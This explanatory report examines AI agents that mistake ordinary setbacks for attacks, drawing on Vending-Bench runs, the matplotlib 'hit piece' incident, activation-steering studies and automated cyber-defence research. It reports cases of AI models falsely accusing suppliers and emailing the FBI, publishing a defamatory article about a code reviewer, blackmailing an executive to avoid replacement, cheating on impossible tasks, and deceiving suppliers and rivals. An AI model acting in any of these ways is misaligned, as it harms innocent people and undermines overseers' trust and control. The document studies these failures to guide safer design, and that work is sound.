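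A language model's judgements can shift without retraining if it reads its own earlier ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The model's usual answer changed in about 15% of comparisons. Answers shifted most on questions that a model had answered inconsistently when asked alone, and five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit interprets the overall result as a drift of about five percentage points towards "no", but that direction is doubtful because the paper's own formula implies the opposite when most earlier answers were "no". In a follow-up with two small models, "yes" became more likely whether the earlier answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

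Results from other experiments also differ in the direction of the shift. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), most models gave documents lower relevance scores after reading highly relevant ones and higher scores after reading poor ones, a shift like the students'. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found the reverse with shopping decisions. The more examples a model had seen of products bought for pleasure, the more likely it was to put the next product in that category. None of these experiments tested judgements about attacks, but they give the depot's owners a reason to have the agent judge each drone in a fresh conversation, as Temkit recommends, unless the earlier drones are relevant evidence.

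Models don't always respond to context, even when they should. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most AI judges of safety kept the large majority of their verdicts regardless of what additional information they received. The verdicts that changed were mainly about less familiar material.

A colleague's confident claim may have more influence than a tentative one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave AI judges notes about the work they were assessing. Verdicts shifted far more after an assertion of a fault than after a request to check for it, and most when the note seemed to come from an expert. On four of five sets of tasks, false claims of failure turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than false claims of success did. The announcement aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was an F-14 was a claim of this kind. An agent that passes a case to another should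 therefore send the evidence but withhold its own verdict, at least until the second agent has made its own judgement.

Warning a model that its information may be wrong can help it catch more faults, but it can also cause more false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested four AI judges that checked documents with the help of an incomplete record and missed faults that the record left out. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of the judges again caught most of these faults, but their false alarms rose back to about their level without any record. They seemed to have stopped relying on the record rather than weighing it case by case. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, but it suggests that an agent warned about a faulty IFF might ignore correct replies as well as missing ones.

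## When language-model agents treat ordinary setbacks as attacks

The AI judges in those tests assessed one short case at a time. An agent that works for weeks also reads its own emails and notes, so an early mistake can affect every later judgement. In several recorded cases, an agent accused someone of serious wrongdoing after an ordinary setback, such as a late delivery or a rejected piece of work.

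### A $2 fee and the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and ordered stock by email. A second agent handled physical jobs such as filling the machine. Each run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The researchers ran nine models, five times each.

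Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it never stocked the machine.

The trouble began when the model wrongly assumed that its order had arrived and told the second agent to fill the machine. The second agent reported an error because there was nothing to load. The model could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery email, but it searched for a support team that did not exist. It also misremembered the rules, thinking that it would fail after ten days without a sale, and announced that it was closing the business.

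The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee. Since the model had already declared the business closed, it treated the charge as unauthorised. It complained to several imaginary departments and then tried to email the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It counted twelve days of fees, or $24, as stolen and considered the remaining $476 to be under attack.

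The model then extended its accusation to the test itself. Whenever a model stops using its tools, Vending-Bench sends an automatic reminder to continue the mission. The model replied that the business was dead and that only the police could deal with it now. It also invented an entry in a federal crime database that listed attempts to "continue non-existent mission" as potential criminal activity. By then the agent was treating its operator's instructions as part of the attack, so another instruction was unlikely to correct it.

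### The supplier who had already delivered

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, accused a supplier instead. It had paid $272.50 for goods, checked its stock once before they arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept the money. The goods later arrived, but the model never checked again. It emailed the supplier every day, giving 30 days' notice of legal action at first and eventually only one second. One email demanded $30,926.50, more than 113 times the price of the order. Almost all of that was compensation for "total business destruction".

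A single early check is very weak evidence of fraud. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 is a fraud who never sends anything, and 30% of honest deliveries have not arrived by the morning of the expected date. If the shelf is empty that morning, the chance of fraud is only about 0.3%. If 0.5% of honest deliveries are still missing a week later, the chance of fraud if the shelf is still empty then is about 17%. The second check is therefore far more informative, and in Haiku's case it would have ended the dispute.

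Both runs followed similar steps. The agent formed a false belief and did not recheck it. When later events conflicted with that belief, it blamed someone else, although its own mistake explained them just as well. It then treated ordinary events as further evidence of wrongdoing, so a routine fee looked like theft and the supplier's replies looked evasive.

The agent's memory may have made this worse. At each step the model received the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, and in a failing run much of that was its own alarmed messages. Temkit found that models' answers shift after they read their own earlier ones, which suggests that rereading these messages could matter, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this directly. They did find that a full memory alone did not explain the failures, because most models kept selling for days or weeks after their memory filled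 up.

Models that misread a delivery usually did not accuse anyone. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages describing what it would do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, claiming to have only a few dollars left when it had about half its starting money. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after noticing that a delivery email was dated later than its attempt to fill the machine. Backlund and Petersson did not count how often the mistake led to a false accusation, paralysis or recovery.

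### Later models and newer tests

Their company, Andon Labs, later ran real vending machines in offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that acted as chief executive over two other agents. Customers wanted refunds, which only the company's staff could issue, and the staff had not replied for about half an hour. In reasoning written mostly in capital letters, the agent described the delay as a nuclear apocalypse that had annihilated the business. It also produced many useless notes in the same style. Andon Labs observed that such language tends to grow more extreme as models talk to themselves and each other, but it saw no model seek power in a way that matched the language.

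The current simulation, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so an agent now has good reason to suspect some of its suppliers. The best models still make money. The leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turning $500 into an average of $15,515 over five runs.

Other recent models have been either too trusting or too suspicious. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as its predecessor had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for test questions, and doubted that its trading partners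 were real. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth.

Fable 5.2 was partly right to treat setbacks as attacks, because the description of its simulation includes warnings about cheating suppliers, bankruptcies and demands for refunds. The same habit would do more harm in a real shop, where most bankruptcies and complaints are genuine.

An agent can also accuse a rival as a tactic. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, relays a TechCrunch account of a contest between models that ran vending machines on the same simulated street. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then sold its own for $2.14. Claude Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight and accused Sol of manipulation, but declined to report it because it considered the move competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus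 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the management and demanded a penalty or disqualification. Sol had broken the agreement first, so it may have complained to get a rival punished, not because it misjudged what the rival had done.

Opus drew a sensible line between competition and fraud, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it also invented rival bids to get lower prices from suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents. Three newer models also deceived suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If agents like these become common in real markets, deception will become more frequent, and a supplier's agent will need to be more suspicious than it is today.

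### A rejected code change

In February 2026 an AI agent made a false accusation against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews code for matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a copy of the first of his four blog posts about the incident. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh had closed the request.

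Shambaugh was applying a project rule. Matplotlib's volunteers were struggling to review a flood of poor AI-written code, so the project required a person to be involved in every new contribution and to show that they understood it. He also had a second reason. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had picked a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explained in his second post that the project sets such tasks aside to help new programmers learn, and that describing this one had taken him longer than fixing it himself would have.

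The agent responded by publishing an article that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI, was insecure and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. In a second article, it listed the lessons it had drawn, including "Fight back" and "Don't accept discrimination quietly". It later apologised.

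The agent was right that the rule treats contributions from AI agents differently, but it wrongly inferred a personal motive from a general rule. Shambaugh would have closed the request whether or not he felt insecure, so closing it was not evidence of insecurity. The project's maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would have rejected the change anyway.

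The article also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its article rather than to his account or the original discussion.

### The persona file

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to act on their computers and online. A file called SOUL.md describes the personality. Six days after the article appeared, the agent's anonymous operator came forward and shared the file, which Shambaugh published in his fourth post, on The Shamblog.

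The file tells the agent that it is a "scientific programming God" and should have strong opinions, though it does not tell the agent to attack anyone. Under the heading "Don't stand down", the file says "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." This implies that the agent will meet bullies, but the file does not explain how to recognise one. It also tells the agent to push back if it is right, which the agent must judge for itself.

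This encourages a hostile reading of disagreement without requiring one. A reviewer who turns down good code could be a bully, a busy volunteer or someone following a rule, but the file mentions only the bully. A well-drafted definition would include a line stating that a refusal is not an attack, and the file has none. It prohibits only being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and "everything else is fair game".

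The operator's other instructions gave the agent a way to act on such a reading. The operator had told it to blog frequently about its work, so it already had somewhere to publish. When it reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", which removed the chance to refer a doubtful case to a person. After the agent reported the bad reaction to its article, the operator told it to act more professionally.

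The operator may not have written the whole file. OpenClaw's default version of it invites the agent to rewrite its own personality as it learns, and the operator did not know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared. If the agent added that line, its written instructions changed without any person deciding to change them. An operator can prevent this by keeping the instructions that define a threat in a file the agent cannot edit.

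### How much the agent did alone

The activity records suggest that software was operating the account. In his third post, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh showed that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours into that stretch. But the records do not show whose idea the attack was, because the pattern would look the same if an operator had sent one short message asking for it.

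Shambaugh set out the evidence for each explanation and gave his own odds.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without direction or approval | The operator denied ordering or reading it. The research and long posts came too fast for a person. The file fits the behaviour. | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved it | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages at the time, and waited six days to come forward. | 20% |
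| A person wrote it or prompted it in a chat, and there was no agent | No one had recorded such an attack before, and people do sometimes pose as AI agents online. | 5% |

These odds are one well-informed person's judgement, and much of the evidence comes from an operator whom nobody can identify. The operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Judging by the surrounding sentences, a "not" is probably missing, but the wording shows how little can be settled from the statement. Nobody can attribute the article to a particular model either, because the operator switched between models from several companies.

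The first two explanations call for different precautions from anyone building a defensive agent. If the agent acted alone, better instructions and a review before publication might have stopped it. If the operator ordered the attack, the instructions worked as intended, and the safeguard would have had to come from the model's training or the website hosting the article.

### Threat and hostility inside a model

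Unlike such stories, experiments can show what happens inside a model, because researchers can measure and change its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did this with agents in a simulated town.

The town had 25 agents, each with its own personality, divided into two arbitrary groups. The researchers varied whether the agents faced a realistic threat (to safety and resources) and whether they faced a symbolic threat (to values and traditions), which gave four conditions. The researchers created these conditions by repeatedly inserting statements into what the agents perceived and remembered, such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". When a condition lacked one of the threats, the statements denied that threat. The agents then planned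 their days, worked and talked for three simulated days.

To find out how the model represented a threat, the researchers gave it short descriptions of a threatening group and matched descriptions of a harmless one. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

v = mean activation (threatening) − mean activation (harmless).

The result, v, is a direction in the model's activations. New descriptions of threats scored higher along the matching direction than harmless descriptions did, and the model represented realistic and symbolic threats differently. The researchers found a hostility direction in a similar way, by telling the model to write hostile and non-hostile responses and comparing the two.

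They then steered the model to test whether these directions influence behaviour, adding a multiple of v to the activations or subtracting it while the model wrote. The model described how an agent would act on meeting someone from the other group, and each response was rated for hostility from 1 to 5.

| Steering | Average hostility |
|---|---|
| Away from hostility | 1.40 |
| None | 1.63 |
| Towards hostility | 4.44 |

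Steering along the hostility direction made responses 5.22 standard deviations more hostile, which is not very surprising, since the researchers had built that direction from hostile responses. Steering towards a threat is more relevant to an agent that treats ordinary setbacks as attacks. It increased hostility by 0.55 standard deviations for a realistic threat and 0.78 for a symbolic one, so representing a threat pushed the model modestly towards hostility. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that the steering may also have overwritten some details of the scene, which could have weakened the effect.

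In the town, realistic threats led to more hostile acts than symbolic threats did, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. If the statistical model coded each threat as absent or present, a realistic threat alone raised the number of hostile acts per hour by about 39%. Adding a symbolic threat to a realistic one made almost no difference. Hostility peaked early and then tended to fall, even though the statements about threats continued.

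Agents committed fewer hostile acts after an hour with more friendly or neutral contact between the groups (coefficient −0.46). The researchers had not programmed this contact, and it was as common in the threat conditions as in the others. Because they also did not assign it at random, agents in a peaceful situation might have both chatted more and fought less. The evidence that contact itself reduces hostility is therefore weaker than the evidence about threats.

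In the vending-machine cases, Haiku wrongly concluded on its own that its supplier was a fraud, whereas the agents in the town experiment were told that a group was dangerous. The experiment's results therefore concern what an agent does once it accepts that a group is dangerous. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of a warning, because agents in the other conditions were repeatedly assured that there was no threat, and most working agents receive neither warnings nor assurances.

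### Desperation, calm and blackmail

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers studied what happens inside a model as its situation gets worse. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded its activations as it read the stories back, and found a direction in those activations for each emotion. The directions also responded to facts. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active as the dose rose to dangerous levels.

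Ordinary setbacks activated the "desperate" direction. Its activation rose when the model noticed it was running out of tokens during a long programming session. In a task with an impossible time limit, activation rose after each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered cheating. Steering made the model cheat more often when it was towards "desperate" and less often when it was towards "calm".

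The researchers also used a scenario in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails the executive.

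Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" activity also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant. Trying to prevent attacks by making an agent less anxious could therefore make them more likely.

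Operators also cannot rely on an agent's tone as a warning. When the researchers reduced "calm" activity, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" activity increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Haiku's false accusation was easy to spot because it threatened the supplier with total legal destruction, but another agent might make an equally unfounded accusation in a polite email.

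Whether these directions should be called "emotions" is disputed. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's research, accepts that they influence the model's output but argues that they do not reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation as emotions do in animals. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. The result of the steering matters more than the name for predicting what an agent will do.

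In the blackmail scenario, unlike in the false accusations, the model was correct about what was happening: the company did plan to replace it. Its mistake was to treat a routine business decision as grounds for an attack. In the terms used for the fuel depot, steering could have widened the category, lowered the threshold or strengthened the response, and researchers can't distinguish these effects from the blackmail rate alone. They could instead steer a model towards "desperate" and ask it only to judge whether ambiguous events, such as a late delivery, were attacks.

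### How often it happens

None of these sources gives a rate for ordinary use. The 22% comes from an unreleased model in scenarios that supplied both a motive and a secret to exploit. The problem also changes from one generation of models to the next. In 2025, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported blackmail by models from across the industry. Their follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), describes four other failures in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

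Vending-Bench has a similar limit, because Backlund and Petersson chose the most striking excerpts from their runs, and all the models they used are now old. Andon Labs usually runs each model only five or six times on the newer test, so even a result with no false accusations would prove little. A model that made none in six runs could still make them in as many as 39% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

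Attacks like the matplotlib incident may be less rare than a single case among so many agents suggests. Shambaugh wrote that OpenClaw and similar software had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers by then. His case became known because he recognised the author as an AI agent, understood how it worked and had time to publish a reply the same day. People who received an angry email from an agent, or lost an account because an agent suspected them, may never have learned what had happened.

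An operator can measure how often an agent makes false accusations by logging every ordinary setback it meets and checking how it responds. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 setback in 1,000 leads to a false accusation, the operator would need to log about 3,000 setbacks with no false accusations.

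## Choosing a response in automated cyber defence

When an agent that defends a network wrongly suspects a supplier, it can disconnect the supplier before anyone has read the alarm, rather than just make an accusation it could later apologise for. Companies already let simpler software act this way. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, note that automated playbooks isolate or reinstall machines when they detect a known attack pattern, without waiting for a person. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends largely on which response the owners have set it to trigger.

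### Harmless traffic that looks like an attack

Attackers usually begin by finding out which machines a network contains and what services they run. University researchers and security companies do the same when they survey the internet. So does a vulnerability scanner, a program that a company runs against its own machines to find weaknesses. These surveys and scans are benign probes, meaning harmless network activity that resembles the start of an attack.

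A scan appears in the network's records as a burst of short connection requests from one address to many machines, or to many ports on one machine (a port number identifies the service a connection is for). Most requests fail, and little data follows. Other routine work resembles later stages of an attack.

| Harmless activity | What the network records | What it resembles | What can tell them apart |
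|---|---|---|---|
| Research scan | Requests to one port on thousands of addresses, mostly unanswered | A search for targets | A source address that the researchers have published |
| Vulnerability scanner | Requests to many ports, then messages that imitate known attacks | A search for a way in | An address and time slot registered with the security team |
| Failed logins | The same wrong password, sent at regular intervals | Password guessing | A recent password change and a familiar machine |
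| Backup | One machine reading thousands of files at night and sending them elsewhere | Data theft | A known destination and schedule |

An agent that sees only the traffic cannot use most of the facts in the last column, because they come from other sources. The facts are also not conclusive, because an attacker who takes over the backup server can copy files on its usual schedule.

An agent can more easily tell a research scan from an attack if it waits to see what follows. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) describes a simulated attacker that finds machines, finds their vulnerable services, exploits one, gains administrator rights and then disrupts a critical server. A research scan stops before the exploit, but if the agent waits for the exploit, the attacker may already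 control a machine.

### A ladder of responses

The agent can start with a mild response and use a stronger one only as the evidence grows.

| Response | Can the owners undo it? | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log more detail | Nothing to undo | Storage and some loss of privacy |
| Slow the connection | Yes, at once | A delay |
| Ask for proof, such as a second password | Yes, at once | A minute of a user's time, though an automated job may fail |
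| Isolate one machine | Usually within minutes, but missed work stays missed | One person or service goes offline |
| Block a whole network | Yes, but only after someone notices the mistake | Everyone on that network loses access, including customers |
| Act on a machine outside the owners' network | Often not | Damage to a stranger, legal liability and possible retaliation |

Which response does more harm can depend on the target. Isolating an online shop's payment server may do more harm than blocking a small network that none of the shop's customers use. Reinstalling a machine is harder to undo than isolating it, because reinstalling can erase unsaved work and evidence of what happened.

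When the owners set the threshold for a response, they should compare that response with the next milder one as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that slowing a connection costs the shop 1 unit if the user is harmless and saves 60 if the user is an attacker. Isolating the machine costs 20 or saves 95. If p is the probability of an attack, isolation is the better choice when

95p − 20(1 − p) > 60p − (1 − p), or p > 19/54,

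which is about 35%. Compared only with doing nothing, isolation seems worthwhile above 20/115, or about 17%. An agent with no way to slow a connection would therefore isolate machines at probabilities between 17% and 35%, where slowing them would have been better.

### Training a defender in simulation

Owners can set these thresholds by hand, or an agent can learn when to respond through reinforcement learning. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward over time. It tries to maximise the expected value of

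G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Learning this way involves many mistakes, so researchers normally train defenders in a simulator, as Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, explain.

CybORG is a widely used simulator and the basis for a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. The second, CAGE 2, simulates a small company network with user computers, office servers and a critical operational server. A scripted attacker starts on a user computer and tries to reach the critical server. The defender can monitor the network, analyse a machine, set up a decoy service, remove malicious software or restore a machine to a clean state.

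Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write the defender's reward at each step as

r = −0.1(h − 1) − s − B − 10I.

The attacker controls h ordinary machines and s servers. B is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and I is 1 if the attacker carries out its final, disruptive action; both are otherwise 0. The best possible score is 0.

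This formula implies a threshold for restoring a computer. Suppose there is a probability p that the attacker controls a certain user computer and would keep it for n more steps. Ignoring discounting and any further spread, restoring the computer incurs a 1-point penalty and prevents an average loss of 0.1np points. It is therefore worthwhile when p is above 10/n, which is 20% if n is 50. For a server, the threshold is only 1/n, or 2% for the same n. Raising the restore penalty from 1 to 3 would triple both thresholds without changing the definition of an attack.

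The penalty for restoring represents the disruption it causes ordinary users. CybORG can also simulate those users directly. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes a "green agent" whose activity generates false positives for the defender. But the CAGE 2 competition did not use this agent in its evaluation, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024). A defender could therefore score well without learning to ignore harmless users. Hicks and colleagues warn that training without such users may produce defenders that stop attacks but badly disrupt normal traffic.

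CAGE 4 includes ordinary users and a team of defenders. The team loses points when users cannot work, when users reach a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts the network (*Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense*, 2024). Users can also let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, 2025). The defenders therefore can't treat every user as permanently safe.

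Even with these penalties, KEEP, one of the two main published defenders for CAGE 4, often acts on machines that the attacker does not control. Rice and colleagues ran it through 100 simulated games of 500 steps. It restored machines about 77 times a game, and the attacker was present in only 45.6% of those cases. It removed suspected malicious software about 103 times a game and was right 24.1% of the time. Roughly 42 restores and 78 removals per game were therefore needless. The attacker was present on about 19% of the defenders' machines at any time, so KEEP's restores were much more accurate than random choices would be, but its removals were only slightly more accurate.

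The overall CAGE 4 score does not reveal these mistakes, because it deducts one point for every restore, whether or not the attacker is there. The published reward tables do not list this deduction. The simulator also deducts points for restore commands that it discards because a defender is still busy with an earlier action. Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule whose restores were correct 65.2% of the time. When it sent commands to busy defenders, it scored 333 points below KEEP, almost entirely because of these deductions. When it waited until they were free, the two scores were not clearly different. A low score may therefore come from badly timed commands as well as from poor judgement about attacks.

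Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real-world use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

### How the reward sets the category

In practice, the threat category of a defender trained this way is the set of observations that make it act. Changing the reward can change that set even if the attacker's behaviour stays the same.

Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in Cyberwheel, another simulator, on a network of 15 machines (*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, 2025). The defender could place a decoy machine, remove one or do nothing. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write reward values for an "aggressive" and a "stealthy" attacker. The attacker's final, damaging action was originally worth 50 points. The aggressive version raised this to 150, and the stealthy version lowered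 it to 15. Both added 50 points for each later step. The defender lost these points if the attacker hit a real machine and earned a reward if the attacker hit a decoy.

The attacker followed the same kind of script under every label, and its action frequencies hardly changed. The defender's behaviour shifted in a direction that depended on the price of a decoy.

| Defender's immediate reward for placing a decoy | Share of actions that placed decoys, "stealthy" attacker | Share, "aggressive" attacker |
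|---|---|---|
| +20 | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| −5 | 34.2% | 22.4% |

The defender placed more decoys against the supposedly aggressive attacker when decoys earned points, and fewer when they were penalised. A designer therefore cannot assume that making an attacker sound more dangerous will make the defender more active.

Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the study reports only one experiment for each combination of attacker and defender. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three random starting points and got average scores ranging from −317 to −190. The stakes in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment were low, since a needless decoy does little harm to ordinary users. If the defender had been isolating machines instead, the same change in numbers could have cut people off from their work.

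A simpler reward may lead to more restrained responses. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders in a faster version of CAGE 2. One group received the standard rewards, while another received a point only for each step on which the attacker was still in the user network and had compromised no machines. The second group used the restore action less often, even though its reward included no penalty for restoring. One possible reason is that a needless restore uses up a turn the defender could have spent stopping a real intrusion.

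The second group was also better at keeping the attacker away from important machines. The attacker gained administrator rights in the office server network 1.31 times per game, compared with 21.80 under the standard rewards. But the attacker disrupted the critical server more often against the second group, 0.28 times compared with 0.03. Whether the simpler reward is better depends on how much worse that disruption is than the other intrusions.

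Owners can also adjust a trained defender without retraining it. Mujtaba and colleagues combine its policy with a second one that protects chosen servers:

π = (1 − α)π_reward + απ_priority.

If the original policy would restore a machine with 70% probability and the second policy with 10%, setting α to 0.5 gives 40%. Owners can change α during an incident as their priorities change. However, the method does not automatically protect harmless users. Mujtaba and colleagues' score for availability (keeping services running) rewards the defender for stopping the attacker's disruption but does not penalise disruption the defender causes by mistake.

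### A trial against human operators

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on a more realistic network of 37 virtual machines. Simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops, and a simulated administrator sometimes ran commands on other machines. An automated attacker spent two hours trying to break in. The defenders could switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

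Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender received a penalty for each machine: its confidentiality and integrity ratings if the attacker controlled it, its availability rating if the defender had switched it off, or half its availability rating if it was blocked. The table shows the average penalties with simulated staff present. One version of the attacker focused on the fastest route to a payroll server, while the other explored more widely.

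| Defender | Disruption, focused attacker | Total cost | Disruption, exploring attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Human operators | 815 | 2,956 | 1,069 | 2,875 |
| Learned agent, trained with false alerts and misses | 4,157 | 5,812 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| Rule that responds to every alert | 8,046 | 9,525 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent, trained without them | 11,770 | 13,205 | 12,456 | 14,270 |

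Against the focused attacker, doing nothing led to less combined damage and disruption than using any of the automated defenders. The best learned agent caused about 3.4 units of disruption for each unit of attack damage it prevented, compared with about 1.1 for the human operators. Against the exploring attacker, responding was more valuable, and the human operators reduced combined damage and disruption by almost three-quarters.

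Only five people took part, three against the focused attacker and two against the other, so the human averages are rough. All five had experience analysing logs. Nyberg and colleagues attribute the participants' low costs to their skill at avoiding false alerts.

Alerts from ordinary work hurt the automated defenders. When the simulated staff were present, the disruption the rule caused while defending against the focused attacker rose from 3,790 to 8,046, and its losses to the attacker rose from 931 to 1,479. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the defender dealt with false alerts.

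The better-performing learned agent had trained with a 1% rate of false alerts and a 1% rate of misses for each type of attack step. Against the focused attacker, it caused about 65% less disruption than the agent trained without those errors.

The defenders had no command to turn a machine back on or remove a block, so the losses from a mistake kept growing. With a decision every 30 seconds, switching off one machine with an availability rating of 4 at the start would lose about 960 units by the end. That is more than the average loss from all the disruption human operators caused when defending against the focused attacker. A command to undo mistakes might have improved the automated results without making the agents any better at recognising attacks.

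### Gating disruptive actions

Another way to limit disruption is to require a second check to agree before the agent carries out a decision such as isolating a machine. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) prove in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this requirement cannot raise the rate of false-alarm responses.

Let D mean that the original agent would take a disruptive action, and G mean that the gate allows it. Then

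P(D and G | harmless) ≤ P(D | harmless).

Adding the gate can only remove disruptive responses, because D holds whenever both conditions hold. If the agent would have acted wrongly on 5 of every 100 harmless cases and the gate stops it in 2 of those 5, the rate falls from 5% to 3%.

The proof says nothing about missed attacks, but the same reasoning applies to them:

P(D and G | attack) ≤ P(D | attack).

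A gate can therefore never increase the share of attacks that the agent stops with disruptive actions. A gate that rejects every action would meet the guarantee but leave the network undefended. Suppose the online shop's agent would respond to 20 real attacks and 1,000 harmless events a day, and the gate allows its responses to 19 of the attacks and 200 of the harmless events. The gate prevents 800 needless responses but also blocks the response to one attack, so it is worth having only if those 800 responses would do more harm than the missed attack.

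The guarantee also assumes that the original agent stays the same. If the owners lower its alarm threshold because they trust the gate to catch mistakes, responses to false alarms could still increase. Zhang and colleagues add that the proof is not a worst-case guarantee against attackers who manipulate the agent's data. It also does not cover errors in the system's learned model of cause and effect.

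One system has a policy that proposes responses and a more cautious one that challenges them. When the two disagree too strongly, the system hands the case to a person. On a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, it flagged 1.8% of harmless cases and caught 96.1% of attacks. Three other detectors flagged between 8.4% and 11.2% of harmless cases, but they differed from the system in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the handover rule contributed. The system's reported precision of 99.7% also implies that about 86% of the test cases were attacks, so its precision would be far lower on a network where attacks are rare.

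### Forged addresses and false evidence

An attacker can make an automatic defender act against innocent parties. Each packet (a small unit of data sent over a network) includes a source address, and the sender can write a false one. Suppose an attacker sends the shop thousands of probes that appear to come from its payment company. The agent detects a scan and blocks the company's address, which stops the shop from taking payments.

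Forging a source address works best with traffic that needs no reply. Two computers must exchange three short messages before they open an ordinary web connection. If the source address is forged, the server's reply goes to that address, so the attacker normally can't complete the exchange. The agent should therefore give a source address little weight until that address has completed a connection. Even then, the address identifies a machine or a shared network, not the person in control.

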